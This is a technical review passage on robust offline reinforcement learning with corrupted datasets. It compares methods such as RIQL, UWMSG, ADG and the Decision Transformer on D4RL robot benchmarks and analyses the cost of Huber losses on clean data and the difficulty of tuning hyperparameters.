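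*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) replaces the table with a linear model. It assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in a large number of known features, of which only $s$ matter, and that an adversary has altered a share $\varepsilon$ of the trajectories. It applies robust regression to the whole target, including the value of the next state. The remaining loss of return is of order $H^3\sqrt{s\kappa\varepsilon}$, where $\kappa$ measures how well the data cover an optimal policy. Ignoring constants, with $H=100$ and $s=\kappa=1$, this is below the largest possible loss of 100 only if fewer than one trajectory in 100 million is corrupt. Moreover, a deep network does not start with known features and must learn them from the corrupted data.

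### Median-of-means

The median-of-means estimator splits $n$ numbers into $K$ blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. Splitting the ten targets with an outlier at −98 into five pairs gives four averages of 100 and one of 1, so the median is 100.

Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, build on a standard guarantee for it. If the numbers have a finite moment of order $1+\nu$, then with $K=\lceil 8\ln(2/\eta)\rceil$ blocks the error exceeds a constant times

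$$\left(\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{n}\right)^{\nu/(1+\nu)}$$

with probability at most $\eta$. For $\eta=0.001$ this takes 61 blocks. As with Huber regression, the advantage over a plain average is that the rare large errors are smaller.

This guarantee assumes independent, clean numbers, and, as Chen and colleagues point out, the estimator was not designed for corrupted data. The median is safe as long as most blocks contain no corrupted numbers. At a corruption rate of $c$, a block of $b$ numbers is clean with probability $(1-c)^b$. This probability stays above one half for blocks of up to 68 numbers when $c$ is 1 percent, but is already 0.49 for blocks of two when $c$ is 30 percent. The median would still remove extremes that are rare among the corrupted numbers, but not a shift that most blocks share.

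Zhu and colleagues apply the idea to value learning by splitting the trajectories into $K$ parts, training a separate Q-function on each, and taking the median of their outputs for every state and action. Their method ROAM uses this procedure to evaluate a given policy, and ROOM uses it to learn one. With heavy-tailed rewards, ROAM's errors were 1.5 to 30 times smaller than those of the non-robust versions, and ROOM scored about 1.3 to 3 times as high as the original algorithms on several D4RL tasks.

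This design avoids a weakness of RIQL's ensemble, whose networks all train on the same records and targets. In ROOM, only one network trains on any given wrong record. Even if that network memorises the record, the others can outvote that network, provided they generalise correctly to that state and action. The split also keeps trajectories whole, so each transition stays in the same part as the record that follows it. This was not the case in the experiments where Yue and colleagues kept a random 1 percent of transitions and values diverged.

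At a corruption rate of 0.3, however, about 30 percent of the next states in each part are wrong. If IQL collapses on the full Hopper dataset, it will probably collapse on each smaller part, and the median of several collapsed estimates is no better. This prediction is a conjecture, because Zhu and colleagues designed the method for heavy-tailed rewards in otherwise correct data.

### Uncertainty weighting

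Ye and colleagues keep the squared loss and the targets but give some records less weight. In the simplest version of their analysis, each record has an input $z_i=(s_i,a_i)$, and the learner divides its squared error by

$$\sigma_i^2=\max\!\left(1,\;\frac1\alpha\,\sup_{f,f'}\frac{|f(z_i)-f'(z_i)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_j (f(z_j)-f'(z_j))^2/\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The fraction measures how far two candidate value functions can disagree at this record compared with their disagreement over the whole dataset. It is large for an isolated record and small for one with many similar neighbours. Because the weights depend on one another, the algorithm starts with all of them at 1 and recomputes them until none of the $\sigma_i^2$ changes by more than a factor of 2.

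A total corruption of $\zeta$ can increase the fit's error by as much as about $\sqrt\zeta$ without weights, and by about $\alpha\zeta$ with them. The weighted increase stays constant if the learner sets $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/\zeta$. This requires knowing $\zeta$, so Ye and colleagues tune the strength of the weighting in their experiments.

The formula uses neither the reward nor the next state, so it does not identify wrong targets. It gives isolated records a low weight whether they are right or wrong, which limits the harm a wrong target can do where no neighbours offset it.

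The practical version, UWMSG, adds weights to the ensemble method MSG. It trains ten Q-functions and divides each squared TD error by $\sigma(s,a)^2$, with

$$\sigma(s,a)=\mathrm{clip}\big(\mu\cdot\mathrm{std}_i\,Q_i(s,a),\;1,\;10\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{std}_i$ is the standard deviation over the ten networks and $\mu$ is a tuned constant. Each network computes its target from its own values. If the networks' values for a corrupted next state differ, their targets differ, and their values for $(s,a)$ come to differ too. Unlike the theoretical weight, this weight can therefore respond to a corrupted next state.

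But all ten records in the ten-target example have the same state and action, so they get the same weight and the fit stays at 80.2. The weight also never falls below 1/100, so a target's pull on the fit still grows with its error. At the lowest weight, an error of 1,000 has the same pull as an error of 10 at full weight.

UWAC, an earlier method that Ye and colleagues discuss, instead divides by the variance of the Q-value at the next state. It is meant to discount unfamiliar actions, but this kind of corruption also occurs at the next state. If the variance at the wrong next state were 100 times that at the others, the fit in the example would be 99.8. The method would fail if the networks gave similar wrong values for that state.

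#### UWMSG in two benchmarks

Yang and colleagues compared MSG, UWMSG and RIQL in their own benchmark. These are the mean scores over the three robots under random corruption:

| Corrupted element | MSG | UWMSG | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2.1 | 5.0 | 39.4 |
| Actions | 38.3 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Rewards | 20.3 | 55.6 | 70.5 |
| Next states | 7.2 | 9.6 | 57.6 |

Weighting helps a lot with corrupted actions and rewards but hardly at all with corrupted next states, where UWMSG scores 3.6 on HalfCheetah, 6.5 on Walker2d and 18.7 on Hopper. Behaviour cloning scores higher on all three (35.8, 16.0 and 19.5). Under adversarial next-state corruption, UWMSG scores 10.9, 2.1 and 0.8 on the same tasks.

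Ye and colleagues had reported much better results. Averaged over all their settings, UWMSG's return was about twice that of MSG. With random next-state corruption, it reached 1,425 on HalfCheetah, 2,279 on Walker2d and 2,116 on Hopper, or normalised scores of about 14, 50 and 66. But on Walker2d and Hopper they had corrupted only 10 percent of the next states, at a scale of 0.5, whereas Yang and colleagues corrupted 30 percent at a scale of 1. On these two tasks, MSG without weighting scored about 46 and 48 under the milder corruption and 7.4 and 12.4 under the stronger one, so most of the difference between the two benchmarks was present without the weights. On HalfCheetah, where Ye and colleagues corrupted 20 percent at a scale of 2 in a different dataset, UWMSG did poorly in both benchmarks.

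Yang and colleagues speculate that UWMSG scores low because its explicit uncertainty estimates are unstable. Another possible reason is that MSG learns its policy by searching for actions with high Q-values. IQL's score also dropped to almost zero when Yang and colleagues gave it a policy step of that kind. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about the weighting itself. A fairer test would keep IQL's imitation step and divide its loss for $Q$ by the ensemble variance, measured at $(s,a)$ in one run and at the next state in another. TRACER's entropy weighting is the closest to this, but it leaves the TD loss unweighted.

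## When the corrupted next state is also the following state

So far, corrupting a next state has left the copy of that state in the following record intact, because the benchmark of Yang and colleagues stores each transition as a separate tuple. In a log that keeps a single reading per time step, both records use the same reading, so one wrong reading corrupts both. IQL's scores depend heavily on whether an experiment uses separate or linked storage.

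### Separate copies and single readings

Yang and colleagues give four reasons for corrupting the copies separately. First, testing each element separately shows which is the most vulnerable. Second, each stored element of a tuple can become corrupted independently. Third, in theoretical work on contaminated data, an adversary can change any part of a tuple. Fourth, value-learning programs usually load complete tuples into memory, where a fault or an intruder can change one copy and miss the other. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not cover datasets without explicitly saved next states.

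Linked storage is the better model of a faulty sensor. A joint encoder produces one reading per time step, and a program later cuts the sequence into tuples, so both copies of a faulty reading contain the same error.

Separate corruption is also easy to detect if the order of the records is known. When only next states are wrong, any $s'$ that differs from the state in the following record must be corrupted, and copying that state over it repairs the damage. Even in shuffled data, a next state that matches no recorded state is suspicious. The learners in the benchmark don't run such checks, which would find nothing under linked storage because the two copies match.

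### What the link should change

The following is reasoning, not measurement. If $\hat s_t$ replaces the state at time $t$, two records change:

$$(s_{t-1},\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1},\,\hat s_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(\hat s_t,\,a_t,\,r_t,\,s_{t+1}).$$

With separately altered next states, $V(\hat s_t)$ is an extrapolation. With linked storage, the record that starts at $\hat s_t$ trains it. If the networks fit that record, then $V(\hat s_t)\approx Q(\hat s_t,a_t)\approx r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$, and the target for the preceding record becomes

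$$r_{t-1}+\gamma r_t+\gamma^2V(s_{t+1}).$$

The corrupted state drops out, leaving a two-step target made of genuine rewards and the value of a later state, so the target should not be extreme.

A smaller error remains because each corrupted state occurs only once. Suppose a state has two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, so that $V$ should be 7 at $\tau=0.7$. A corrupted copy of that state occurs with only one of the two actions, so $V$ converges there to 0 or 10. The error is −7 or +3, which is no larger than the difference between the actions' values. But the error averages −2, and this bias accumulates over many backups.

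The networks can benefit without fitting each record exactly. At a corruption rate of 0.3, $V$ trains on about 120,000 noisy postures from Hopper's 402,000 transitions. Only the last state of each trajectory, about one in 200 states on Hopper, has no record starting from it.

However, $Q$ and the policy now learn from wrong inputs, and only $0.7^2=49$ percent of records are fully intact, compared with 70 percent when only next states are wrong. Wrong inputs can hide small differences that matter for control. Suppose two joint angles each have a standard deviation of 1 and usually move together, so that their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Uniform noise at $\epsilon=1$ in 30 percent of the states adds a variance of 0.2 to the difference, whose true variance is 0.01. A linear policy fitted by least squares would then respond to the difference with only $0.01/0.21\approx5$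 percent of the correct strength. A neural network can do better if it learns to recognise impossible postures.

### Scores under linked corruption

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, store whole trajectories and corrupt states, actions or rewards. The noise formulas, the rate of 0.3 and the scale of 1 are the same as before, but there is no longer a separate next state to corrupt. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, adopt this design and add scores for IQL. The table sets their results for random corruption on the full medium-replay data beside the original ones for separate storage:

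| Method and robot | Next states only | States only | Linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, HalfCheetah | 36.7 | 21.4 | 19.2 |
| IQL, Walker2d | 17.7 | 27.2 | 17.5 |
| IQL, Hopper | 1.3 | 52.0 | 47.6 |
| CQL, HalfCheetah | 29.2 | 9.0 | 15.9 |
| CQL, Walker2d | −0.2 | 19.4 | 39.9 |
| CQL, Hopper | 0.8 | 42.8 | 55.4 |
| RIQL, HalfCheetah | 43.1 | 27.3 | 19.9 |
| RIQL, Walker2d | 78.2 | 28.4 | 14.2 |
| RIQL, Hopper | 51.5 | 62.4 | 34.0 |

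IQL no longer collapses on Hopper with the linked data. It scores 47.6 instead of 1.3, even though the data contain as many wrong next states as before, with the same noise, and wrong inputs as well. CQL recovers on both Hopper and Walker2d, where it scored 34.4 and 33.7 in separate runs by Xu and colleagues. These recoveries would be expected if the collapse comes from evaluating the network at states on which it never trained.

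Training length is a possible confounder, because a shorter run might end before a collapse. Xu and colleagues train the value-learning methods for 1 million steps, and Liu and colleagues list the same length for IQL and CQL, whereas the original experiments ran for 3 million. A cleaner test would corrupt both copies of the same states in a single code base, once with shared noise and once with independent noise. If IQL did equally well in both, training on noisy states would be enough to prevent the collapse. If it did better with shared noise, the exact match between the corrupted next state and the following state would matter too.

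RIQL loses its advantage, averaging 22.7 over the three robots while IQL averages 28.1. Over all twelve datasets that Liu and colleagues tested with random state corruption, RIQL and IQL score about the same, at 24.7 and 24.9. The Huber loss has little to correct if the targets are no longer extreme, and it does little about wrong inputs in any case.

RIQL's low scores on the full data are partly due to shorter training, as Xu and colleagues point out after comparing learning curves. Its averages are also lower than in the original benchmark with corrupted actions (57.8 against 72.7) and rewards (60.4 against 70.5), where storage makes no difference. With corrupted states, its average falls from 39.4 under separate storage to 22.7 when the copies are linked, only slightly more than it falls with corrupted actions. So there is little sign that linking the copies makes corrupted states much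 more harmful to RIQL.

Xu and colleagues argue that RIQL and UWMSG are sensitive to linked corruption because their Q-values depend on the next state. That explanation seems incomplete, because on all three robots IQL scores about the same under linked corruption as it does when only the states are corrupted and every next state is correct. Wrong input states probably cause much of the damage.

The explanation based on extrapolation at unfamiliar next states therefore still holds, and the linked results strengthen it. The ranking of corruptions and the large benefit of RIQL do not carry over, at least for data with one reading per time step. Conclusions about corrupted rewards should hold under either arrangement, because each reward belongs to only one record.

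### Smaller datasets

Xu and colleagues were mainly interested in limited data. They kept 10 percent of the trajectories for the three robots, which leaves between 20,000 and 33,000 transitions each. They also used Kitchen, in which a robot arm performs household tasks, and 1 percent of the expert data for Adroit, a simulated hand. The table gives mean scores under random state corruption, with those for IQL taken from Liu and colleagues:

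| Data | Behaviour cloning | IQL | RIQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots, full | 26.2 | 28.1 | 22.7 | 42.1 |
| Three robots, 10 percent | 8.6 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 20.1 |
| Kitchen, full | 16.8 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 33.3 |
| Adroit, 1 percent | 57.8 | 40.2 | 38.1 | 84.7 |

On the reduced robot data, IQL and RIQL barely improve on behaviour cloning, and on Adroit they do much worse. Missing links between transitions cannot explain this, because the samples consist of whole trajectories, whereas Yue and colleagues sampled single transitions.

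Memorisation may be part of the reason, because a network that can fit each record separately gains little from a Huber loss. The Q-network for Hopper has far fewer parameters than the full dataset has transitions, but more than twice as many parameters as the reduced dataset has transitions. RIQL still scored 40.2 on the reduced Hopper data with corrupted rewards, twice the score of behaviour cloning, so its values were of some use.

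### A method without bootstrapped targets

The Decision Transformer receives the last 20 time steps, each with a state, an action and the return-to-go, which is the sum of the recorded rewards from that step to the end of the trajectory. It learns to predict the recorded action by minimizing squared error. At test time, the user specifies the return to aim for. Training uses no value estimates, so a wrong state cannot produce an extreme target.

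The Decision Transformer's scores with wrong states in the original benchmark are hard to compare with RIQL's, because one wrong state in its data corresponds to two separate corruptions in RIQL's. Under linked storage, both methods train on data with the same errors. On the full robot data, the Decision Transformer then scores 42.1 and RIQL 22.7, but RIQL scores 5 to 8 points higher than the Decision Transformer when actions or rewards are corrupted instead.

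The Decision Transformer's advantage could come from the absence of bootstrapping, but also from its larger network, the earlier states in its input or its conditioning on the return. Yang and colleagues attribute its resistance to wrong states to this history of earlier states. When the current state is wrong, the previous one is still intact in 70 percent of cases. Xu and colleagues varied the components and found that more transformer blocks helped on both the robots and Kitchen. Longer histories helped mainly on Kitchen, and the return-to-go mattered more on the robots.

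The policy network matters too. In another experiment, they gave RIQL a transformer policy and left its value networks unchanged. Its overall performance improved significantly, especially on Adroit, although its targets still came from bootstrapping. Heavy-tailed targets therefore do not explain the whole gap between the methods.

The Decision Transformer shows that the corrupted datasets contain enough information to learn a much better policy than RIQL does. To isolate the effect of bootstrapping, one could keep IQL's networks and policy step and replace the target $r+\gamma V(s')$ with the discounted sum of recorded rewards. If this version did well where ordinary IQL collapses, the bootstrapped target would be responsible. Because this version would lose some of IQL's ability to combine good parts of different trajectories, the experiment would also need a comparison on clean data.

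Xu and colleagues also built a Robust Decision Transformer, which raises the average score on the full robot data from 42.1 to 46.9. It randomly drops features of the embedded inputs during training and gives each action or reward label the weight $e^{-\beta\delta^2}$, where $\delta$ is the prediction error. A label's influence on training therefore shrinks towards zero when it is far from the prediction, whereas under a Huber loss it would stay constant. The method also replaces actions and rewards that differ strongly from its predictions. Replacing states in the same way lowered the scores, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting high-dimensional states from corrupted data.

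### Repairing the states before training

Liu and colleagues repair the states with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. Their method, ADG (Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery), changes only the dataset, so any offline method can train on the result.

A standard diffusion model adds increasing amounts of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to a clean sample $x$,

$$x^k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon,$$

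and trains a network to predict $\epsilon$. Here $\bar\alpha_k$ falls towards 0 as $k$ goes from 1 to 100. If some of the samples are already corrupted, the network learns to treat their errors as genuine data. ADG therefore trains its detector only at steps $k\ge30$, where the added noise is strong enough to make clean and corrupted samples look similar.

The detector then examines each state in a window of 11 consecutive time steps. If it predicts a lot of noise in the middle state, that state is probably corrupted. For corruption of size $\iota$ and a prediction error with variance $\sigma_k^2$, the signal-to-noise ratio is

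$$\frac{\iota^2\,\bar\alpha_k}{(1-\bar\alpha_k)\,\sigma_k^2}.$$

If $\sigma_k$ is the same at every step, the ratio is highest at the smallest permitted $k$, so ADG uses $k=30$ for detection as well. A lower limit would give a clearer signal but would let more of the corruption into training.

ADG rescales the noise scores to between 0 and 1 and flags states above 0.20. A second diffusion model trains on the unflagged states and uses the surrounding time steps to reconstruct the flagged ones. Detection and repair were much worse when the models were given only one time step, improved as the window grew to seven steps, and then levelled off. On the full Walker2d data, the procedure takes 0.78 hours, compared with 3.9 hours for training IQL.

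With random state corruption, repair improves the average score of both methods on every group of datasets:

| Data | IQL | IQL after ADG | RIQL | RIQL after ADG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots, full | 28.1 | 43.0 | 22.7 | 44.5 |
| Three robots, 10 percent | 10.1 | 15.8 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Kitchen, full | 21.1 | 38.7 | 28.3 | 40.4 |
| Adroit, 1 percent | 40.2 | 52.0 | 38.1 | 64.6 |

Under linked corruption, repairing the data helps IQL far more than RIQL's changes to the learner do. The gains from repair are smaller on the reduced robot data, where the diffusion models also have less training data. They are smaller under adversarial state corruption as well. Over all twelve datasets, repair raises IQL's score from 32.2 to 37.9 and RIQL's from 31.1 to 39.4.

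Deleting the flagged states instead of repairing them did not consistently help IQL or RIQL. Liu and colleagues got better results with repaired data than with data from which they had removed every corrupted sample, including those the detector missed. They attribute this to the loss of data and sequential information. Deletion may also reintroduce extrapolation. At a corruption rate of 0.3, dropping every record that contains a wrong state leaves 49 percent of the records. In 30 percent of those, no remaining record starts from the genuine next state, so $V$ is never trained there.

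ADG corrects a state in both records at once, so we cannot tell from its gains whether better targets or better inputs matter more. Using the repaired state only as $s'$ in one run and only as $s$ in another would separate the two effects.

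## What the remedies cost on clean data

A robust loss limits the influence of every target that lies far from the rest, including correct targets that are merely rare. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.05 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, with no reward on the way and $\gamma=1$. Its true value is the mean, 5. Under a Huber loss with $\delta=1$, the rare targets pull the fit $q$ upwards with a total force of 0.05, and the common ones pull it down with a force of $0.95\,q$. The forces balance at

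$$q=\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx0.053,$$

so the loss hides 99 percent of the action's value.

If the rare state is worth −100 instead, the true value of the dangerous action that can lead to it is −5, but the Huber fit is −0.053. A safe alternative that always returns −1 is much better, but the Huber loss ranks it below the dangerous action. At $\beta=3$, the policy would imitate a record of the dangerous action about 17 times as strongly as a record of the safe one.

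The fit moves towards whichever outcome is more common, so it also overrates likely successes:

| Chance of 100 (otherwise 0) | True value | Huber fit, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 | 0.05 |
| 30 percent | 30 | 0.43 |
| 60 percent | 60 | 99.33 |
| 95 percent | 95 | 99.95 |

Under this loss, an action that returns 100 in 60 percent of cases gets a higher value estimate than one that always returns 90. Raising the threshold reduces the error only slowly. In the 5 percent case, the fit is $\delta/19$, which reaches the true value at $\delta=95$. At that threshold, a wrong target of 100 has exactly the same effect as it does under squared loss.

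Bootstrapping can make the error much larger. Suppose a walking robot earns 3 per step and has a 1 percent chance of falling at each step, which ends the episode, and that falls can't be predicted from the state. At $\gamma=0.99$ the true value satisfies $V=3+0.99\times0.99\,V$, so it is about 151. The Huber loss with $\delta=1$ almost ignores the falls and gives 299. A slower gait that earns 2 per step and never falls is better, with a value of 200, but under the Huber loss it ranks far below the risky gait.

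No choice of loss removes this problem. Suppose the action in the first example always leads to a state worth 0, but 5 percent of the recorded next states are wrong and the network values them at 100. The targets are the same as before, but the right answer is now 0 instead of 5. Any rule that uses only the targets must give the same answer in both cases. Squared loss is right when the outcomes are genuine, and the Huber loss is nearly right when they are errors. Clipping targets to the range of possible returns does not harm genuine outcomes, but it would not remove the false ones here, because 100 is a possible return.

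Some logs contain other information that can distinguish genuine rare outcomes from corrupted records. For example, if only the separate copy of the next state is corrupted, the state in the following record shows whether a rare outcome was genuine.

### Squared and robust losses without corruption

A robust estimate sacrifices much less accuracy when the noise is symmetric. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a Huber estimate with a threshold of $1.345\,\sigma$ needs about 5 percent more data than the mean to reach the same accuracy. As the threshold shrinks towards 0, the estimate approaches the median, which needs 57 percent more.

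The robot simulators in the corruption benchmark are deterministic. Scores on them can show whether a robust loss slows learning or fits less accurately, but they give little evidence about how it handles rare outcomes. A fair test would need an environment with random events, such as a robot occasionally slipping.

*Revisiting Rainbow* (Ceron and Castro, 2021), which Yang and colleagues mention, found that the Huber loss did no better than squared error on clean data from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Deep Q-learning programs had commonly used the Huber loss until then. The experiments used online learning, so the result is only loosely relevant to a fixed dataset.

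Learning values by classification avoids the bias in the first example. With bins at 0 and 100, minimizing cross-entropy gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, whose mean is exactly 5. The result would be the same if the rare targets were errors. The benefits that Farebrother and colleagues reported for classification in 2024 therefore do not come from discarding rare targets. Because classification keeps these targets, it is a safer replacement for squared loss on clean data but protects less against corruption.

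#### Losses that favour large errors

Some of the best results on clean offline data come from a loss that does the opposite of a Huber loss. Extreme Q-learning (XQL), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps squared loss for $Q$ but trains $V$ by minimising

$$e^{u/\beta}-\frac{u}{\beta}-1,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

Here $\beta$ is a temperature. At $\beta=1$, an action whose $Q$ lies 1 above $V$ pushes $V$ upwards with a gradient of magnitude 1.7, and one whose $Q$ lies 5 above does so with a gradient of magnitude 147. A single inflated $Q$-value could therefore make $V$ far too high.

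*Quantile Q-Learning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces this loss with quantile regression, whose gradient does not grow with the error. Its method, QQL, also trains the values partly on actions proposed by the policy. On clean medium-replay data, the paper reports average scores across Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah of 70.9 for IQL, 76.0 for XQL and 79.3 for QQL. A method can therefore limit the gradient for $V$ and still score well on clean data, but the comparison changes several things at once. It also doesn't show how a robust loss for $Q$ would affect clean scores, because QQL keeps squared loss there.

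Both methods assume that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which often describes the largest of many noisy values. This distribution is skewed and has a kurtosis of 5.4. If clean TD errors had this shape, they would look moderately heavy-tailed without any corruption, and a Huber loss with a very small threshold would miss their mean by $0.21\beta$. A bias of this size at every step would add up to $21\beta$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Measuring the skewness and kurtosis of TD errors on clean D4RL data would be a simple way to check the Gumbel assumption for IQL.

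### RIQL without corruption

Yang and colleagues plot scores on Walker2d at a corruption rate of 0, and Liu and colleagues plot clean averages for IQL and RIQL, but neither group gives the numbers. Yang and colleagues do give each method's average score under corruption and its average percentage loss relative to clean data. Dividing the score by one minus the fractional loss gives a rough estimate of the clean score. For RIQL under random corruption, this is $60.0/(1-0.17)\approx72$.

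| Method | Implied by random corruption | Implied by adversarial corruption | Clean score in Gao and colleagues' comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.8 | 23.7 | 26.9 |
| CQL | 61.5 | 80.1 | 72.6 |
| IQL | 63.4 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| EDAC | 74.6 | 75.3 | – |
| RIQL | 72.3 | 72.1 | – |

The two estimates should be equal because the clean data are the same. They nearly are for most methods, but for CQL they differ by almost 19 points. This is probably because averaging percentages gives a different result from calculating the percentage change of an average, so the other estimates could also be off by several points.

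On these figures, RIQL beats IQL by about 10 points on clean data. But IQL scores 70.9 in Gao and colleagues' comparison, close to RIQL's 72, so Yang and colleagues' IQL baseline may have been weak. RIQL also normalises the states, while the IQL baseline does not. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which normalisation made little difference on clean data, but that work used another method. They list tuned settings only for corrupted datasets, so it is hard to say how RIQL would perform on clean data with default settings.

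Tests with corrupted actions are another check on whether the Huber loss hurts performance, because they give it little to correct. On AntMaze, with 20 percent of the actions corrupted, RIQL averages 47.8 and IQL 49.0. The difference is within the noise, even though successes are sparse in these mazes and a loss that ignored rare good outcomes might have done badly. On medium-expert data for the three robots, RIQL averages 99.7 with 30 percent of the actions corrupted, while IQL averages 97.0 on the clean version in Gao and colleagues' comparison. Neither result suggests that the Huber loss lowers scores much in deterministic tasks, at least after tuning.

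An ablation without corruption would be more informative. It would add normalisation, the Huber loss and the quantile estimator to IQL one at a time, keep each setting fixed across datasets, and test every variant both in the standard simulators and in modified ones with random slips.

### Low quantiles and scarce data

The quantile penalty also applies to clean records, although it is smaller there. It does harm where it is uneven, and it can be uneven because the networks tend to disagree more where there are few records.

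Suppose a state has two actions that are both truly worth 100. One is common in the data, and the networks' estimates for it have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other is rare, with a standard deviation of 3. Using the normal approximation for the quantile penalty and $\beta=3$:

| Estimator | Penalty, common action | Penalty, rare action | Weight of a rare record relative to a common one |
|---|---|---|---|
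| Minimum of two, as in IQL | 0.30 | 1.77 | 1/84 |
| Five networks, α = 0.1 | 0.46 | 2.73 | 1/920 |
| Five networks, α = 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 1/43 |
| Five networks, median | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At $\alpha=0.1$, the policy practically ignores the rare action and would still prefer the common one even if the rare one were truly worth 2 points more. In a dataset with many mediocre trajectories and a few excellent ones, the excellent actions are the rare ones. IQL has a similar problem on clean data, and the problem is somewhat milder for RIQL at $\alpha=0.25$.

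Pessimism about rare actions can also be useful, because a high estimate based on a few records is often wrong. Whether it helps on balance depends on the dataset, and none of the papers discussed here varies $\alpha$ on clean data.

Results on small datasets are consistent with the remedies lowering performance on clean data, but do not isolate that effect. On 1 percent of the Adroit expert data, which is 50 trajectories per task, Xu and colleagues report an average of 39.1 for RIQL with corrupted rewards and 69.7 for behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning does not use rewards, so the corruption did not affect it, and the wrong rewards may explain part of the gap. With corrupted states, ordinary IQL did about as badly as RIQL on these tasks, so RIQL's quantile is unlikely to be the main problem.

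### Running time

RIQL takes about 6 percent longer to train than IQL. Yang and colleagues measured 9.2 seconds per epoch of 1,000 training steps for RIQL and 8.7 for IQL, which adds 25 minutes to IQL's 7.25 hours over 3,000 epochs. On other hardware, and with 1,000 epochs on Walker2d, Liu and colleagues measured 4.14 hours for RIQL and 3.90 for IQL. Both methods are much faster than CQL, which took 22.8 seconds per epoch in Yang and colleagues' tests.

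The number of epochs matters more. RIQL needed only 1,000 epochs on the reduced datasets of Xu and colleagues but probably needs more on the full ones, and tripling the training time adds far more computation than the additional Q-functions do. Their Decision Transformer took 44.0 seconds per epoch, compared with 14.9 for RIQL, but finished in 1.22 hours because it trained for only 100 epochs.

Searching for settings takes even longer. Training once with each of Yang and colleagues' 24 combinations of $K$, $\alpha$ and $\delta$ takes 184 hours at 7.67 hours per run, and four seeds each would take a month on a single machine. If the best settings differ between datasets, the search has to be repeated for each one.

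### Tuning with only corrupted data

The best settings differed between cases. For the three robots, Yang and colleagues list one choice for each robot, corrupted element and type of attack, and these 24 choices include 11 different combinations of $K$, $\alpha$ and $\delta$. Only 4 of the 24, all for adversarial corruption, match the settings they favoured when all four elements were corrupted at once ($K=5$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=1$). On one AntMaze dataset they used $\delta=0.05$, which is outside the range they say they searched.

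The RIQL paper does not report how the settings were selected, and the only evaluation it describes is a test in the clean simulator. If the settings were chosen for the highest test score and the same runs were reported, chance could have inflated the result. With random next-state corruption on Hopper, RIQL's score has a standard deviation of 8.1 over four seeds, so the average has a standard error of about 4. The best of 24 equally good combinations of settings would then score roughly 8 points too high on average. With adversarial corruption, where the standard deviation is 21.1, the inflation would be roughly 21 points. Real combinations are not equally good, which reduces the effect, and both figures are well below RIQL's gains over IQL under the same types of corruption.

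A user with only a corrupted dataset and no simulator has a harder problem, because any records held back to measure the error are corrupted as well. If nine held-back targets are 100 and one is −98, the mean squared error is 3,528 for an estimate of 80.2 and 3,916 for the Huber estimate of 99.89, so choosing the lower error selects the estimate that the outlier has distorted. The median absolute error would be lower for the Huber estimate. On the clean example at the start of this section, however, it would also be lower for 0.053 than for the correct value of 5.

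Bootstrapping also means that each run produces its own targets, so a low TD error cannot identify the best settings. A network that assigns the value 0 to every state and action has TD errors no larger than the rewards, but its values are useless. Fu and colleagues noted in 2020 that methods for estimating a policy's return from recorded data were unreliable even on clean data. Wrong next states would distort the estimates of many of these methods in the same way as they distort IQL's.

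Xu and colleagues reduced the tuning for their Robust Decision Transformer by choosing settings for each group of tasks instead of each dataset. They used almost the same settings for random and adversarial corruption. But within the Adroit group, they set the coefficient for down-weighting badly predicted actions to 0.1 when states or rewards were corrupted and 10 when actions were. They also corrected actions only when the actions were corrupted, and rewards only when the rewards were. Someone who didn't know what was wrong with their data would first have to find out whether the states, actions or rewards were corrupted.

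### Setting the threshold from the data

The Robust Decision Transformer sets the scale of its outlier test from the data. It keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its prediction errors and computes $z=(\text{error}-\mu)/\sigma$ for each action or reward. It then replaces the actions and rewards with a high $z$.

Frequent outliers can hide from such a test by inflating $\sigma$. If a share $c$ of the labels has the same large error and the rest have none, each outlier has

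$$z=\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}},$$

however large its error is. This is 9.9 at $c=0.01$ but only 1.5 at $c=0.3$. Xu and colleagues recommend a cut-off parameter of about 5, which would miss every outlier in the second case if it applied directly to $z$. Their printed rule multiplies the parameter by $\sigma$ again, which lowers the cut-off when $\sigma$ is below 1 but makes it depend on the units of the data. In their test with corrupted actions, the corrected actions did move close to the true ones.

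For a Huber loss, a threshold proportional to the median absolute TD error would be more stable. If the clean errors are normally distributed and 30 percent of the targets are wrong by a large amount, the median absolute error is 58 percent higher than on clean data, no matter how wrong those targets are. The threshold would also follow the TD errors as they change during training. None of the papers discussed here tests this rule on corrupted next states. The rule would not help with rare outcomes, though. When 95 percent of the targets agree, the median absolute error is close to 0, so the threshold shrinks and the fit moves even closer to the median.

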